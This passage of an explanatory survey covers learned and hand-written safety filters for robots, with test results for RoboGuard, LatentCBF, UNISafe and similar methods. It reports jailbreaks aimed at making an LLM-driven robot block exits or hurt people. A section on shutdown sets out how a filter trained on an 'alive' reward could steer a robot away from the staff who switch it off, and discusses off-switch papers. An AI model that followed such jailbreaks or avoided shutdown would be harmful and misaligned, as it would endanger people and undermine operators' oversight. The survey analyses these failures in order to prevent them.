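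Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. The goal was to make the robot do things such as block an emergency exit or knock a shelf onto someone. In simulation, the strongest jailbreak prepared in advance succeeded in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker with full access to RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of jailbreak succeeded in every attempt without RoboGuard and in none with it.

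RoboGuard's final plan is proven to obey the generated rules, so the remaining failures came from missing or wrong rules. In some tests, the second language model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When it had to write the rules without first reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks in an office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The proof therefore guarantees safety only if the language model writes the right rules, which Ravichandran and colleagues could only test statistically.

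### Reading and changing a rule

An engineer can change one hand-written constraint and leave the others alone. For example, if a formula allows the robot to grab a book only after turning on the coffee machine, the engineer can replace the coffee machine with a lamp. To make the same change to a learned filter, the engineer would have to relabel examples and retrain the network. Retraining could also change the filter's other behaviour, which the engineer could check only by testing.

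Formulas can be hard to read, though. The rule "you can visit hallway at most three times" becomes a formula that mentions the hallway 13 times. Yang and colleagues rely on experts to check each translation, and cite a study in which even experts found it easier to verify a formula than to write one.

### Unfamiliar situations

A hand-written rule applies in any situation where its terms make sense. The stopping-distance rule works for a wall of any colour, even if no car has approached one like it before. A network trained on images of grey walls may not work for walls of other colours.

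But the rule's assumptions can also fail. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 24 metres to stop from 12 m/s. A car 20 metres from the wall would satisfy the rule for dry roads and still hit it. Similarly, if 3 litres a second flowed into the water tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could cause an overflow.

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield guarantees safety only in environments that match its model. If the environment does something the model rules out, the game used to build the shield counts as won, and the shield need not block any later action. An engineer who wants the machine to stop after such an event has to add that rule separately.

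An object missing from the robot's map can be as serious as a wrong model. In one real-robot test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard first let the robot explore because the map contained no people. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard generated a rule against driving into them. It would not have generated that rule if the robot's sensors had missed the person.

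Learned filters can recognise dangers that nobody listed, but they depend on the examples they learned from. Nakamura and colleagues state that even if their method computes the safety value perfectly, its assurance holds only with respect to the training data.

### Who decides what failure means?

With a learned filter, people still have to specify safety by deciding which examples count as failures. In a simulated driving test, Nakamura and colleagues trained the network on images, but they used a hand-written rule to label an observation unsafe if the car was less than half a metre from the centre of an obstacle. For the bag of sweets, someone has to decide whether one fallen sweet is a spill.

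Labels can also miss events that everyone would call failures. A simulator records every contact between objects, but data from real robots often don't record collisions directly. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes inferring collisions from sudden forces and from differences between the commanded and actual movement. A light touch may produce neither, so the predictor would learn that it was safe.

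### When shutdown counts as failure

Suppose a warehouse robot learns from the "alive" reward described earlier. Staff switch the robot off at its charging bay every evening, and the training program treats the end of each recording as a failure. The predictor then gives low scores to actions that lead to the bay. When the planner proposes driving there, the filter blocks the action, and a backup policy trained on the same reward may steer the robot away from the staff. None of the viability filter experiments discussed here has tested this case, but it follows from how the filters work.

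*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines the same problem in other learning systems. It describes a robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors because these interruptions make outdoor work less rewarding. Orseau and Armstrong therefore look for methods that eventually learn the same behaviour with or without interruptions. Q-learning, a standard method, can have this property because it updates its estimates using the best available next action, even if an interruption forced a different one.

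*The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asks when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person's decision. The action has a value U to the person, who knows U, but the robot doesn't. If the person always makes the right choice, the three options are worth

- E[U] for acting,
- 0 for switching off,
- E[max(U, 0)] for waiting.

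Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, as long as the person makes no mistakes. If U is equally likely to be +4 or −4, acting and switching off are both worth 0 on average, while waiting is worth 2. If the robot is certain that U is +4, waiting is worth no more than acting, and it can be worth less if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

Applying these two papers to viability filters is an inference, since neither discusses them. The robot in the game has a reason to accept a shutdown because it is uncertain about what its operator wants. A viability predictor has fixed failure labels and does not represent that uncertainty, so the designer has to build acceptance of shutdown into the labels.

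The training labels can treat an orderly shutdown as permanent survival. With the "alive" reward, the robot would then receive the full remaining score of 1/(1 − γ) when someone switches it off. The label still has to depend on the situation, because switching off a drone in mid-air makes it crash. If the planner ranked plans by survival alone, a robot that can switch itself off would get the best possible score by doing so immediately. Using the filter as a veto avoids this, because the planner still chooses among the accepted actions according to its task.

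### Deriving rules from a learned model

Some systems learn how the world responds to actions, then use logic to work out which actions are safe. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents one such system, SPICE. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition now that guarantees a desired result later. SPICE learns a model of a single step, approximates that model near the current state with linear equations, and works backwards from the safety rule to a condition on the next few actions.

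In their example, a car must keep its speed v at or below 1. Its acceleration a changes the speed by 0.1a per step, and unpredictable noise adds or subtracts up to 0.01. The car starts at 0.9. If the noise is as bad as possible, staying within the limit for two steps requires

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1 and 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1,

which simplifies to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. If the planner proposes a₀ = 1, SPICE looks for the closest first action for which a safe second action exists. Anderson and colleagues give the answer as 0.8, which is correct if the car can't brake in the second step. If it can, a₀ = 0.9 is safe as long as the car then brakes by at least 0.1.

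People can read these conditions, but they are only as reliable as the learned model. If the model has a 1% chance of a significant error at each step, the safety theorem guarantees only a 95% chance of being safe after five steps. SPICE also has no protection during its first round of data collection, because it has no model yet.

Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with a similar program that used a learned safety critic instead of logic. They counted safety violations during training on ten simulated tasks and report that SPICE had 73% fewer on average. Most of that reduction comes from two tasks, where SPICE had 6 violations compared with 2,389 and 2 compared with 124. Averaged the same way, the reduction on the other tasks is only about 8%, excluding two where neither program had any violations.

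The learned critic did better than SPICE on three tasks. Anderson and colleagues suggest that SPICE's linear approximation may be too crude for these tasks, and that its short look-ahead may miss dangers that a critic trained on long-term outcomes can detect. Extending the look-ahead is difficult because the approximation is accurate only near the current state.

### Learned ranking under a hard shield

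Zhong and colleagues keep the learned and hand-written parts separate. A planner proposes up to 16 short action sequences. A world model predicts their results, and a network scores them for progress, collisions and other risks. A shield with eight fixed checks removes the sequences it classifies as unsafe, and the robot starts executing the best-scoring sequence that remains. If none remains, the robot makes a safe stop.

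One check rejects sequences that enter a forbidden area. Another requires that the robot can still carry out its safe stop after the part of the sequence it is about to execute, which generalizes the stopping-distance rule. The shield has no learned parts, so an error in a network can change which permitted sequence the robot chooses but can't make the shield permit a sequence it would otherwise reject.

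Zhong and colleagues tested the combination in simulation on ten long manipulation tasks, with 600 runs for each version:

| Version | Task completed | Collision | Robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With a one-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% |
| With the full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| With learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With ranking and the full shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |

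The full shield led to far fewer collisions than the one-step check, but the two differ in more than lookahead, so lookahead may not explain the whole difference. Adding ranking to the shield helped the robot complete more tasks and get stuck less often. Compared with ranking alone, the combination raised the share of completed tasks from 59% to 62%, a gain that could easily be chance, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. It also cut collisions from 9% to 3%, which is too large a drop to be easily explained by chance, so the clearest benefit of adding the shield to ranking was fewer collisions.

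"Hard" describes how strictly the shield applies its checks, but 3% of runs still ended in a collision. Zhong and colleagues list hazards that the shield can miss, such as a transparent obstacle, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

The network was also trained to give calibrated risks, so that about 70% of the sequences it rates at 70% risk lead to collisions. Without this part of the training, the average gap between predicted and actual risk rose from 4 to 14 percentage points, while the network's ability to tell dangerous sequences from safe ones barely changed. A threshold on the predicted risk would therefore be much less reliable, even though the network would rank sequences almost as well.

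On the robot's own computer, a complete decision took 590 milliseconds, but the shield's checks took 14. The design therefore runs the shield at every control step and uses the learned ranking when it is ready in time. Otherwise, the robot continues with the planner and the shield alone.

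## Can the filter work from camera images?

The stopping-distance rule for the car needs its distance from the wall and its speed, but a robot with a camera receives neither. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and the exact method for computing a viability kernel becomes impractical with more than about six numbers. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compress each image into a latent and do the whole safety calculation on latents. They call the result a latent safety filter.

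### Building a latent safety filter

The engineer first trains a world model on a robot's recorded camera images and actions. The model's encoder turns each image into a latent, and its transition model predicts the next latent from the current one and the robot's action. A single image doesn't show how fast an object is moving, so the encoder also receives the model's prediction from the previous step. The recordings should include random movements and failures as well as successes, because the model has to predict what bad actions lead to.

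People then label images as safe or failed, and a small network learns to give each latent z a score ℓ(z), which serves as the margin function. Training minimises

average of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} over safe images + average of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)} over failures.

With δ = 0.5, the loss is zero for safe images that score at least 0.5 and for failure images that score at most −0.5. If δ were zero, a network could achieve zero loss by giving every image a score of zero.

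The labels cover only failures that are already visible, so nobody has to label the images in which the sweets are still in the bag but bound to fall out. The program learns which latents lead unavoidably to failure by reinforcement learning inside the world model, much as Dyna-SAuR trains its filter. Each practice run starts from the latent of a recorded image, because an arbitrary latent may not correspond to any real scene. A critic learns the safety value of each action from the discounted safety Bellman equation, with ℓ as the margin. The backup policy takes the action with the best safety value or, as in FAITH, an action generated by a second network.

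While the robot is working, the encoder converts each new image into a latent, and the critic scores the planner's proposed action. The backup policy takes over unless the score is above a threshold.

An engineer can train the failure classifier after the world model, or add the safety labels to the world model's training so that they also affect the latent. The choice can matter because, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent, and the filter then has to treat them alike.

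Some world models predict several possible next latents with different probabilities, and the method averages their safety values. Suppose every safe outcome has a value of 1 and every doomed outcome a value of −1. The average is then positive whenever the chance of a doomed outcome is below 50%, so a filter with a threshold of zero would accept an action with a 40% chance of a doomed outcome. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the filter could instead use the worst of several sampled outcomes.

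Seo and Bajcsy (2026) extend this idea in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*. Their filter plans for the worst next latent state within a set of plausible ones, and conformal calibration determines the size of that set. They report that the filter cut the failure rate on a real robot arm from 44% to 13%. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that an overly optimistic model can delay the filter's intervention until it is too late, so planning for the worst case is particularly useful with such a model.

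### A car, a cluttered table and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car, for which they could also compute the exact answer. The car moves at a constant 1 m/s and can turn at most 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 80 cm. It must avoid a disc with a radius of 50 cm.

A short calculation shows what the filter has to learn. If a car heading straight for the middle of the disc turns as hard as it can, it follows a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres. To miss the disc, the centre of that circle must be at least 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 metres from the centre of the disc. The car must therefore start turning at a distance of at least

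√(1.3² − 0.8²) ≈ 1.02 metres.

The edge of the disc is 0.5 metres from its centre, so for the last half metre the images show a car that hasn't hit anything but can no longer avoid a collision.

The world model learned from 2,000 recorded drives with random steering, each lasting up to five seconds. Each imagined practice run lasted 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds. The filter classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no errors.

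Nakamura and colleagues then started the car in 250 states from which the exact solution could avoid the disc. The backup policy learned from images kept the car safe in 240 of them. A policy trained with the car's true position and equations of motion kept it safe in 246, so using images instead led to only six more failures. The second policy's four failures show that reinforcement learning can produce an imperfect policy even without a camera.

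In the second test, a simulated robot arm could touch, push and tilt the objects around it as long as none fell over, so a rule against all collisions would have forbidden movements that the task permits. The filter reduced the share of runs with a violation from 36% to 20%, but with 50 runs this difference could be due to chance. Nakamura and colleagues also compared the filter with a penalty for violations and with training under a limit on the average safety cost. They report that the filter was better at preventing failures without leaving tasks unfinished.

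The third test used a real Franka arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. Its task policy, learned by imitating human demonstrations, often pulled the bag up badly. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. If the filter made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 3% of the time. The 63.6% decrease that Nakamura and colleagues report is relative; the spill rate fell from 73% to 27%.

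The same filter did not interfere with a second imitation policy that was already good at the task. It also corrected a person steering the arm by remote control, and it worked with bag colours and backgrounds absent from the training images. The tests with a human operator were demonstrations without failure rates. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes latent filters as valuable in practice although they lack strict guarantees.

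### AnySafe: choosing the failure with a picture

Training the failure classifier fixes what counts as failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define failure after training by supplying an example image. In the main test, a robot arm sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush. If the user supplies a picture of chocolates in one area, the filter keeps the chocolates out of that area. The user can protect a different area by supplying a different picture, without retraining the filter.

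The encoder turns the user's picture into a latent c, and the margin of the current latent z is

−sim(z̃, c̃).

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A small network, the projector, shortens z and c to z̃ and c̃. It learns from pairs of images with known positions to make the similarity high when the car or the chocolates are in nearly the same place in both.

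The current scene counts as a failure if its margin is at most δ. To set δ by conformal calibration, the user labels held-out pairs of images that should count as the same failure. With 99 such pairs and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, δ is their 90th-smallest margin. The filter then has at least a 90% chance of recognising a new pair of the same kind.

Changing δ doesn't require retraining either. Subtracting δ from every margin lowers every safety value by δ, because a minimum or maximum falls by δ when all of its terms do. Comparing the original values with δ therefore gives the same decisions as recomputing them from the reduced margins and comparing them with zero. But the 90% guarantee covers only the similarity between images, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the critic adds little error.

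During training, the program treats randomly chosen recorded images as the forbidden outcome, so the critic learns safety values for many possible constraints. Agrawal and colleagues tested it with 50 constraint images on a simulated car like the one above. They compared it with filters that knew the car's true state and with filters trained only to avoid a disc in the middle:

| Filter | Unsafe states rated safe | Viable starts kept safe |
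|---|---|---|
| True state, one fixed constraint | 3.0% | 96.0% |
| True state, any constraint | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| Images, one fixed constraint | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |

AnySafe kept the car safe about as often as the fixed image filter, although it misclassified unsafe states as safe twice as often. Without the projector, it missed almost half of the unsafe states. The raw latents describe the whole image, so two latents can be similar for reasons unrelated to the car's position.

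The projector also discards information that the critic needs. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the filter only projected latents, it kept the car safe in just 50.4% of the runs they started, because the projector had preserved the car's position but not its heading.

When Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the filter for larger forbidden radii, it became more cautious, as intended. At radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, but 8% to 12% of runs at each setting still entered the forbidden area.

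For the real arm, Agrawal and colleagues trained the world model on 300 human-controlled sweeps and 1,000 random ones. They then recorded 30 sweeps that brought the chocolates close to a forbidden area and replayed them with the filter on. With AnySafe, the chocolates were within the minimum distance of the forbidden position less than 2% of the time. Three fixed filters, each trained for a different region, did worse, but they were at a disadvantage because many forbidden areas did not match any of the three regions. In a separate replay with a forbidden area between two of the regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

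This is good evidence that one filter can handle many positions. But a person could write the same constraints as distance rules if the robot tracked the car or the chocolates, and the projector needed position labels anyway. Neither test covers a failure such as a spill, which was the original reason for working with images. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the user's picture resembles the images used to train the world model.

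Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, replace the picture with a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid certain objects. A network trained on images, text and robot data combines the camera images, the sentence and the arm's position into one latent, so the critic can give the same scene different safety values under different instructions. In simulated pick-and-place, wiping and stacking tasks, the filter reduced violations but transferred only partly to constraints it had not been trained on.

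### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A filter that switches to a backup policy can prevent a failure but also prevent the task from being finished. For example, it can stop the bag of sweets from spilling by never letting the arm lift it. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentCBF, a filter that changes the proposed action only as much as necessary.

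A control barrier function is a function B that is positive in a set of safe states, from each of which some action satisfies

B(next state) ≥ α · B(current state),

where α is at least 0 and below 1. The filter picks the action closest to the planner's that meets this condition. With α = 0.9, B can fall by at most 10% per step, so it can go from 0.6 to 0.54 and then to 0.486, but it never reaches zero. A switching filter with a threshold of zero would let the value drop from 0.6 to 0.01 in a single step before taking over. The barrier condition starts to limit actions earlier, when a small correction is still enough.

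LatentCBF uses the critic's safety value as B, after subtracting a small allowance ε for errors:

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α(V(z) − ε).

Q(z, a) is the value of the candidate action, and V(z) is the value of the backup policy's action. The program samples 7,600 candidates based on the planner's and the backup's actions, then picks the passing candidate closest to the planner's action. If none passes, the backup takes over. The critic scores all the candidates in about 10 milliseconds. When the program had to predict each candidate's next latent before scoring it, 30 candidates took 115 milliseconds, and the computer ran out of memory at 50.

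### Why a yes-or-no label makes the value jump

Small corrections require a safety value that falls gradually as danger approaches. A failure classifier doesn't provide one, because people label images only as safe or failed. The car approaching a wall at 12 m/s shows the difference. Suppose one margin is its distance from the wall and the other is 1 before a crash and −1 after it:

| Distance from the wall | Safety value, distance margin | Safety value, yes-or-no margin |
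|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 8 | 1 |
| 13 m | 1 | 1 |
| 12.1 m | 0.1 | 1 |
| 11.9 m | −0.1 | −1 |

Both columns have the correct sign everywhere. But with the yes-or-no margin, every action that leaves the car able to stop scores 1, so the filter can't rank gentle braking above driving on, and the value changes only once the car can no longer stop.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues relate the steepness of the value to that of the margin. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. They prove that

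L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}, if γL_f < 1,

where V is the safety value, ℓ the margin, γ the discount factor and L_f the largest factor by which the distance between two states can grow in one step. Under this condition, a gradual margin guarantees a gradual value. The bound does not prove that a steep margin always produces a steep value, but the table shows that it can.

The condition is also hard to meet. With γ = 0.995, the setting for the real robot, L_f has to be below about 1.005, so the distance between two nearby states can grow by only about half a percent per step. Contact between objects can easily make it grow faster. The paper acknowledges that the assumptions may fail for latents and uses the theorem to motivate smoothing the margin.

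To do so, it borrows a method from the training of image generators. The new training total for the margin has three parts:

λ₁ · (average ℓ over failures − average ℓ over safe images) + λ₂ · average of (‖∇ℓ‖ − β)² + λ₃ · (penalty for a wrong sign).

The λs are weights. The first part pushes the scores of safe images above those of failed images. The second keeps the slope of ℓ close to a small number β at points between safe and failed latents, so the score falls gradually. The third makes ℓ cross zero at the boundary between safe and failed images.

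This uses the same yes-or-no labels as before. In simulation, it reduced the largest step-to-step jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. Classification remained about as accurate, with an F1 score of 0.991 compared with 0.981.

### Teaching the critic about ordinary actions

Even with a smooth margin, the filter can fail if the critic was trained on the wrong actions. In ordinary training, the imagined runs follow the backup policy, which may never grasp the bag. The critic then learns how safe it is to leave the bag alone but gets almost no training on dragging or lifting it. During the task, however, the filter needs accurate scores for those actions.

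LatentCBF therefore lets the task policy control about half of the imagined runs. On the real arm, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues tested this with a fixed diagonal lift that, without a filter, always spilled the sweets. The full method removed the upward part of the movement and slid the bag along the table. A version trained without the task policy's runs moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials, but each method had only ten trials.

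Mixing the runs also changes what the critic estimates. After a task action, the training target is computed as if the task policy also chooses the next action, even though the backup could take over. If the task policy acts unsafely, the critic's score can therefore fall below the true safety value.

### Results with smooth correction

In simulation, a car had to steer between two obstacles using a task policy that was safe in 41% of runs. The table shows the results of 100 runs for each filter. Correction size is the average change in turning rate when the filter intervenes, and the turning rate ranges from −2 to 2.

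| Filter | Safe runs | Average correction |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, yes-or-no margin | 97% | 1.5 |
| Small corrections, yes-or-no margin | 97% | 1.3 |
| Switching, smooth margin | 100% | 2.0 |
| Small corrections, smooth margin (LatentCBF) | 100% | 1.1 |

The paper reports that LatentCBF's corrections were on average 45% smaller than those of a switching filter that used the smooth margin. That filter made larger corrections than the original switching filter, and LatentCBF's were about 27% smaller than the original's. The averages don't account for how often each filter intervened, so a filter that made frequent small changes could alter the drive more overall.

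The main test on the real arm used the bag of sweets again. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues deliberately trained the task policy on both good and bad grasps. They chose one starting position where the policy always behaved unsafely, one where it always behaved safely, and one where its behaviour varied. The table shows how often the arm lifted the bag without a spill in 20 trials from each position.

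| Filter | Unsafe start | Safe start | Varied start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| Switching, smooth margin | 10% | 100% | 5% | 38% |
| Small corrections, yes-or-no margin | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% |

None of the filters allowed a spill in 60 trials. But with the first two filters, the arm failed to lift the bag in nearly every trial that would otherwise have ended in a spill. Small corrections did better than switching only when the margin was also smooth.

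LatentCBF's average success rate was twice as high, mostly because of the unsafe start, where it guided the arm to a safe grasp every time. The average weights the three starting positions equally, so the gain in everyday use would depend on how often unsafe starts occur. From the varied start, the arm still failed to lift the bag in 60% of trials. Some corrections moved the arm into positions its task policy had not learned to handle, so it stayed safe but could not finish the lift.

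## Why does the filter sometimes accept fatal actions?

A filter can give a fatal action a high safety value if objects behave differently than they did in the training data, or if the latent state leaves out something important. In most tests so far, objects behaved as they had in training. Even when a filter is right 98% of the time, a planner that searches many actions may find one of its mistakes.

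### A car that moves faster than its model predicts

In *When World Models Lie*, John Cao and Somil Bansal trained a world model on images from 1,500 simulated drives. They then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training.

The simulated car described earlier, which must avoid a disc with a radius of 50 cm, shows why this matters. At 1 m/s, it has to start turning 1.02 metres from the centre of the disc. At 1.5 m/s with the same maximum turning rate, its tightest circle grows from 0.8 to 1.2 metres, so it has to start turning at

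√(1.7² − 1.2²) ≈ 1.20 metres.

A filter that is exactly right about the slower car would let the faster car drive straight for 18 centimetres past the point where it can no longer avoid the disc.

In Cao and Bansal's example, three existing filters let the car hit an obstacle. The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues does not adjust to prediction errors. UNISafe and ACoFi try to detect unreliable predictions, but the signals they use barely changed in the slippery zone.

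### When several networks make the same mistake

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced UNISafe to deal with gaps in the training data. In one of the paper's examples, no training drive enters a certain forbidden region. When the world model simulates the car driving in, the predicted car suddenly jumps to a safe place. A critic trained on such predictions would learn that the region is harmless.

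Like Dyna-SAuR, UNISafe counts uncertain predictions as failures. Several networks each predict a probability distribution for the next latent, and their disagreement is

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the networks agree about how random the outcome is. If they make narrow but different predictions, u is large. The new margin is

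min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ℓ(z) is the failure classifier's margin, ε is the limit on disagreement and κ is a scaling factor. The margin is negative whenever u exceeds ε, so the critic learns to avoid actions that lead there.

In the slippery zone, the networks all made similar wrong predictions. Suppose each predicts that the car will move 5 centimetres in the next step, but it moves 7.5. Every prediction is off by 2.5 centimetres, yet u is zero because the predictions are identical. Cao and Bansal found no noticeable difference between the scores inside and outside the zone, and u stayed below its limit until the car crashed.

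Seo and colleagues used conformal calibration to choose ε so that u rarely exceeds it on data like the training data. This keeps false alarms rare, but they could not bound how often UNISafe fails to detect an unfamiliar situation, because they had no labelled examples of such situations.

UNISafe can still work well when the data lack a whole region. In the first version of their paper, Seo and colleagues describe a driving test in which none of the 1,000 training drives entered the forbidden region, yet UNISafe recognised 95% of the unsafe states. Raising ε by 0.3 cut this share to 43%. A method that judged only whether the predicted latent looked familiar recognised just 56%, because world models often turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking latent.

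In a harder simulation from the same version, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with randomness also counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

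UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the plain latent filter, but a fifth of the runs still failed. Counting randomness as uncertainty prevented few additional failures and left many more tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues also tried two training methods that make the critic more pessimistic without measuring uncertainty. Filters trained this way failed in 33% and 41% of runs, so general pessimism was not a substitute for measuring epistemic uncertainty.

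### Predictions that drift back to familiar states

Disagreement can also miss errors that build up over a long prediction. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues studied this in *Biased Dreams* (2026), using recurrent state-space models, the type of world model that Cao and Bansal used. They trained models of four simulated robots, along with five extra networks to measure disagreement. Each model then predicted 50 steps ahead without new observations, and they ran the same actions in the simulator for comparison.

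When a prediction began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted body position kept growing. When a prediction began in a familiar state, disagreement stayed low throughout, and the error also grew.

Berger and colleagues suggest that these models pull predictions towards states that are common in the training data. The networks make similar predictions for such states, so uncertainty falls even though the predicted robot no longer matches the real one. A model that worked directly with positions and speeds did not show this effect. Its predictions became unstable, and its uncertainty stayed high. Dyna-SAuR uses a model of that kind, so its good results may not hold for filters that work from camera images. The evidence for this effect comes mostly from plots of example predictions, and Berger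 and colleagues describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding.

UNISafe partly protects against this. Its safety value keeps the worst margin along a run, so one step of high disagreement makes the whole run count as a failure, even if disagreement falls afterwards. This should catch a sudden jump into unfamiliar states, but not a slow error among familiar states that never raises disagreement above the limit. Berger and colleagues did not test a safety filter, so their results do not show how often such errors lead to false acceptance.

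### A critic that agrees with itself

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), which checks the critic against later observations. ACoFi is designed to raise the filter's threshold when the critic's recent scores have turned out too high.

Before an action, the critic gives it a score Q. After the next image arrives, ACoFi computes what the score should have been from the discounted safety Bellman equation. This new value is called R. The error is

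max{Q − R, 0},

so a score of 5 followed by an R of 3 gives an error of 2. ACoFi takes a safety allowance, q, from its record of past errors and adds it to the threshold that the next proposal must pass.

Ordinary conformal calibration uses a fixed set of examples, but ACoFi uses adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting q as new data arrive. It sets q to the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the past errors, the level that a share 1 − αₜ of them do not exceed. After each step, it updates αₜ:

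αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded q and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and λ controls how fast αₜ adjusts. Huriot and colleagues used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 in their first test. With these values, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the filter stricter, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

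In the slippery zone, ACoFi's error was zero for several steps. Suppose the critic gives an action a Q of 5 and scores the next state highly enough that R is 5.2. The error is zero even if the car can no longer avoid failure and the true safety value is −1. R depends on the same critic as Q, so a mistake that raises both mostly cancels out.

ACoFi's tests have a similar limitation. A simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles averaged 287 unsafe steps per 1,000 without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on α. But Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned safety value was too low, not when the car hit something. The tests therefore show that ACoFi reduced how often that value was too low, which made the car safer only to the extent that the value was accurate.

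The formal guarantee is also about the critic's errors. After T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(Tλ),

where α₁ is the starting value of αₜ. If α₁ is 0.2, this comes to 0.17 after 100 steps and 0.017 after 1,000. The guarantee therefore allows up to 37 misses in the first 100 steps and 217 in the first 1,000, and they may all come when the car is close to an obstacle.

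### Searching for the worst plausible latent

Cao and Bansal use prediction error as a more direct sign that the world model is wrong. The model predicts a latent ẑ for the next step, and the encoder then computes the latent z from the next image. The error is the distance between them, ‖z − ẑ‖. It rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone.

At each step, their filter does the following:

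1. It adds the latest prediction error to a record of earlier ones.
2. It uses adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius that should cover most errors.
3. It predicts the latent that would follow the planner's proposed action.
4. It searches within the radius around that latent for the one with the lowest safety value.
5. It accepts the action only if this lowest value is above the threshold.

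Suppose the predicted latent has a safety value of 0.5, and the value falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction. The lowest value within a radius of 0.5 is 0.4, so a filter with a threshold of 0.15 accepts the action. Within a radius of 2, the lowest value is 0.1, and the filter rejects it. Because the radius grows with the model's recent prediction error, the filter becomes stricter after poor predictions and less strict as they improve.

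A very large radius would include latents that correspond to no possible scene, so Cao and Bansal cap it using errors from held-out runs. The filter starts each run with the radius at this cap because it has no recent errors from which to calculate one.

In the slippery zone, this filter intervened early enough to steer the car around the obstacle, but it can react only after the model has made an error. If a collision were already unavoidable when the car entered the zone, the warning would come too late. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and does not formally guarantee safety.

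The proven result is a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the simulated arm's settings, there is at least a 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than about 30% of steps in a long run. With the real arm's settings, the probability is at least 75% and the limit is about 45% of steps. These bounds are weak, so the case for the method rests on its test results.

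Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. They then made the model's predictions worse by doubling or halving its time step, or by giving it camera images up to four steps old. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain latent filter or ACoFi.

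UNISafe had even fewer failures under these changes, but it often left the task unfinished. Disagreement among its networks, which was too low for the slippery car, was too high for the arm, so the backup policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the arm's many possible contacts and movements made disagreement more common.

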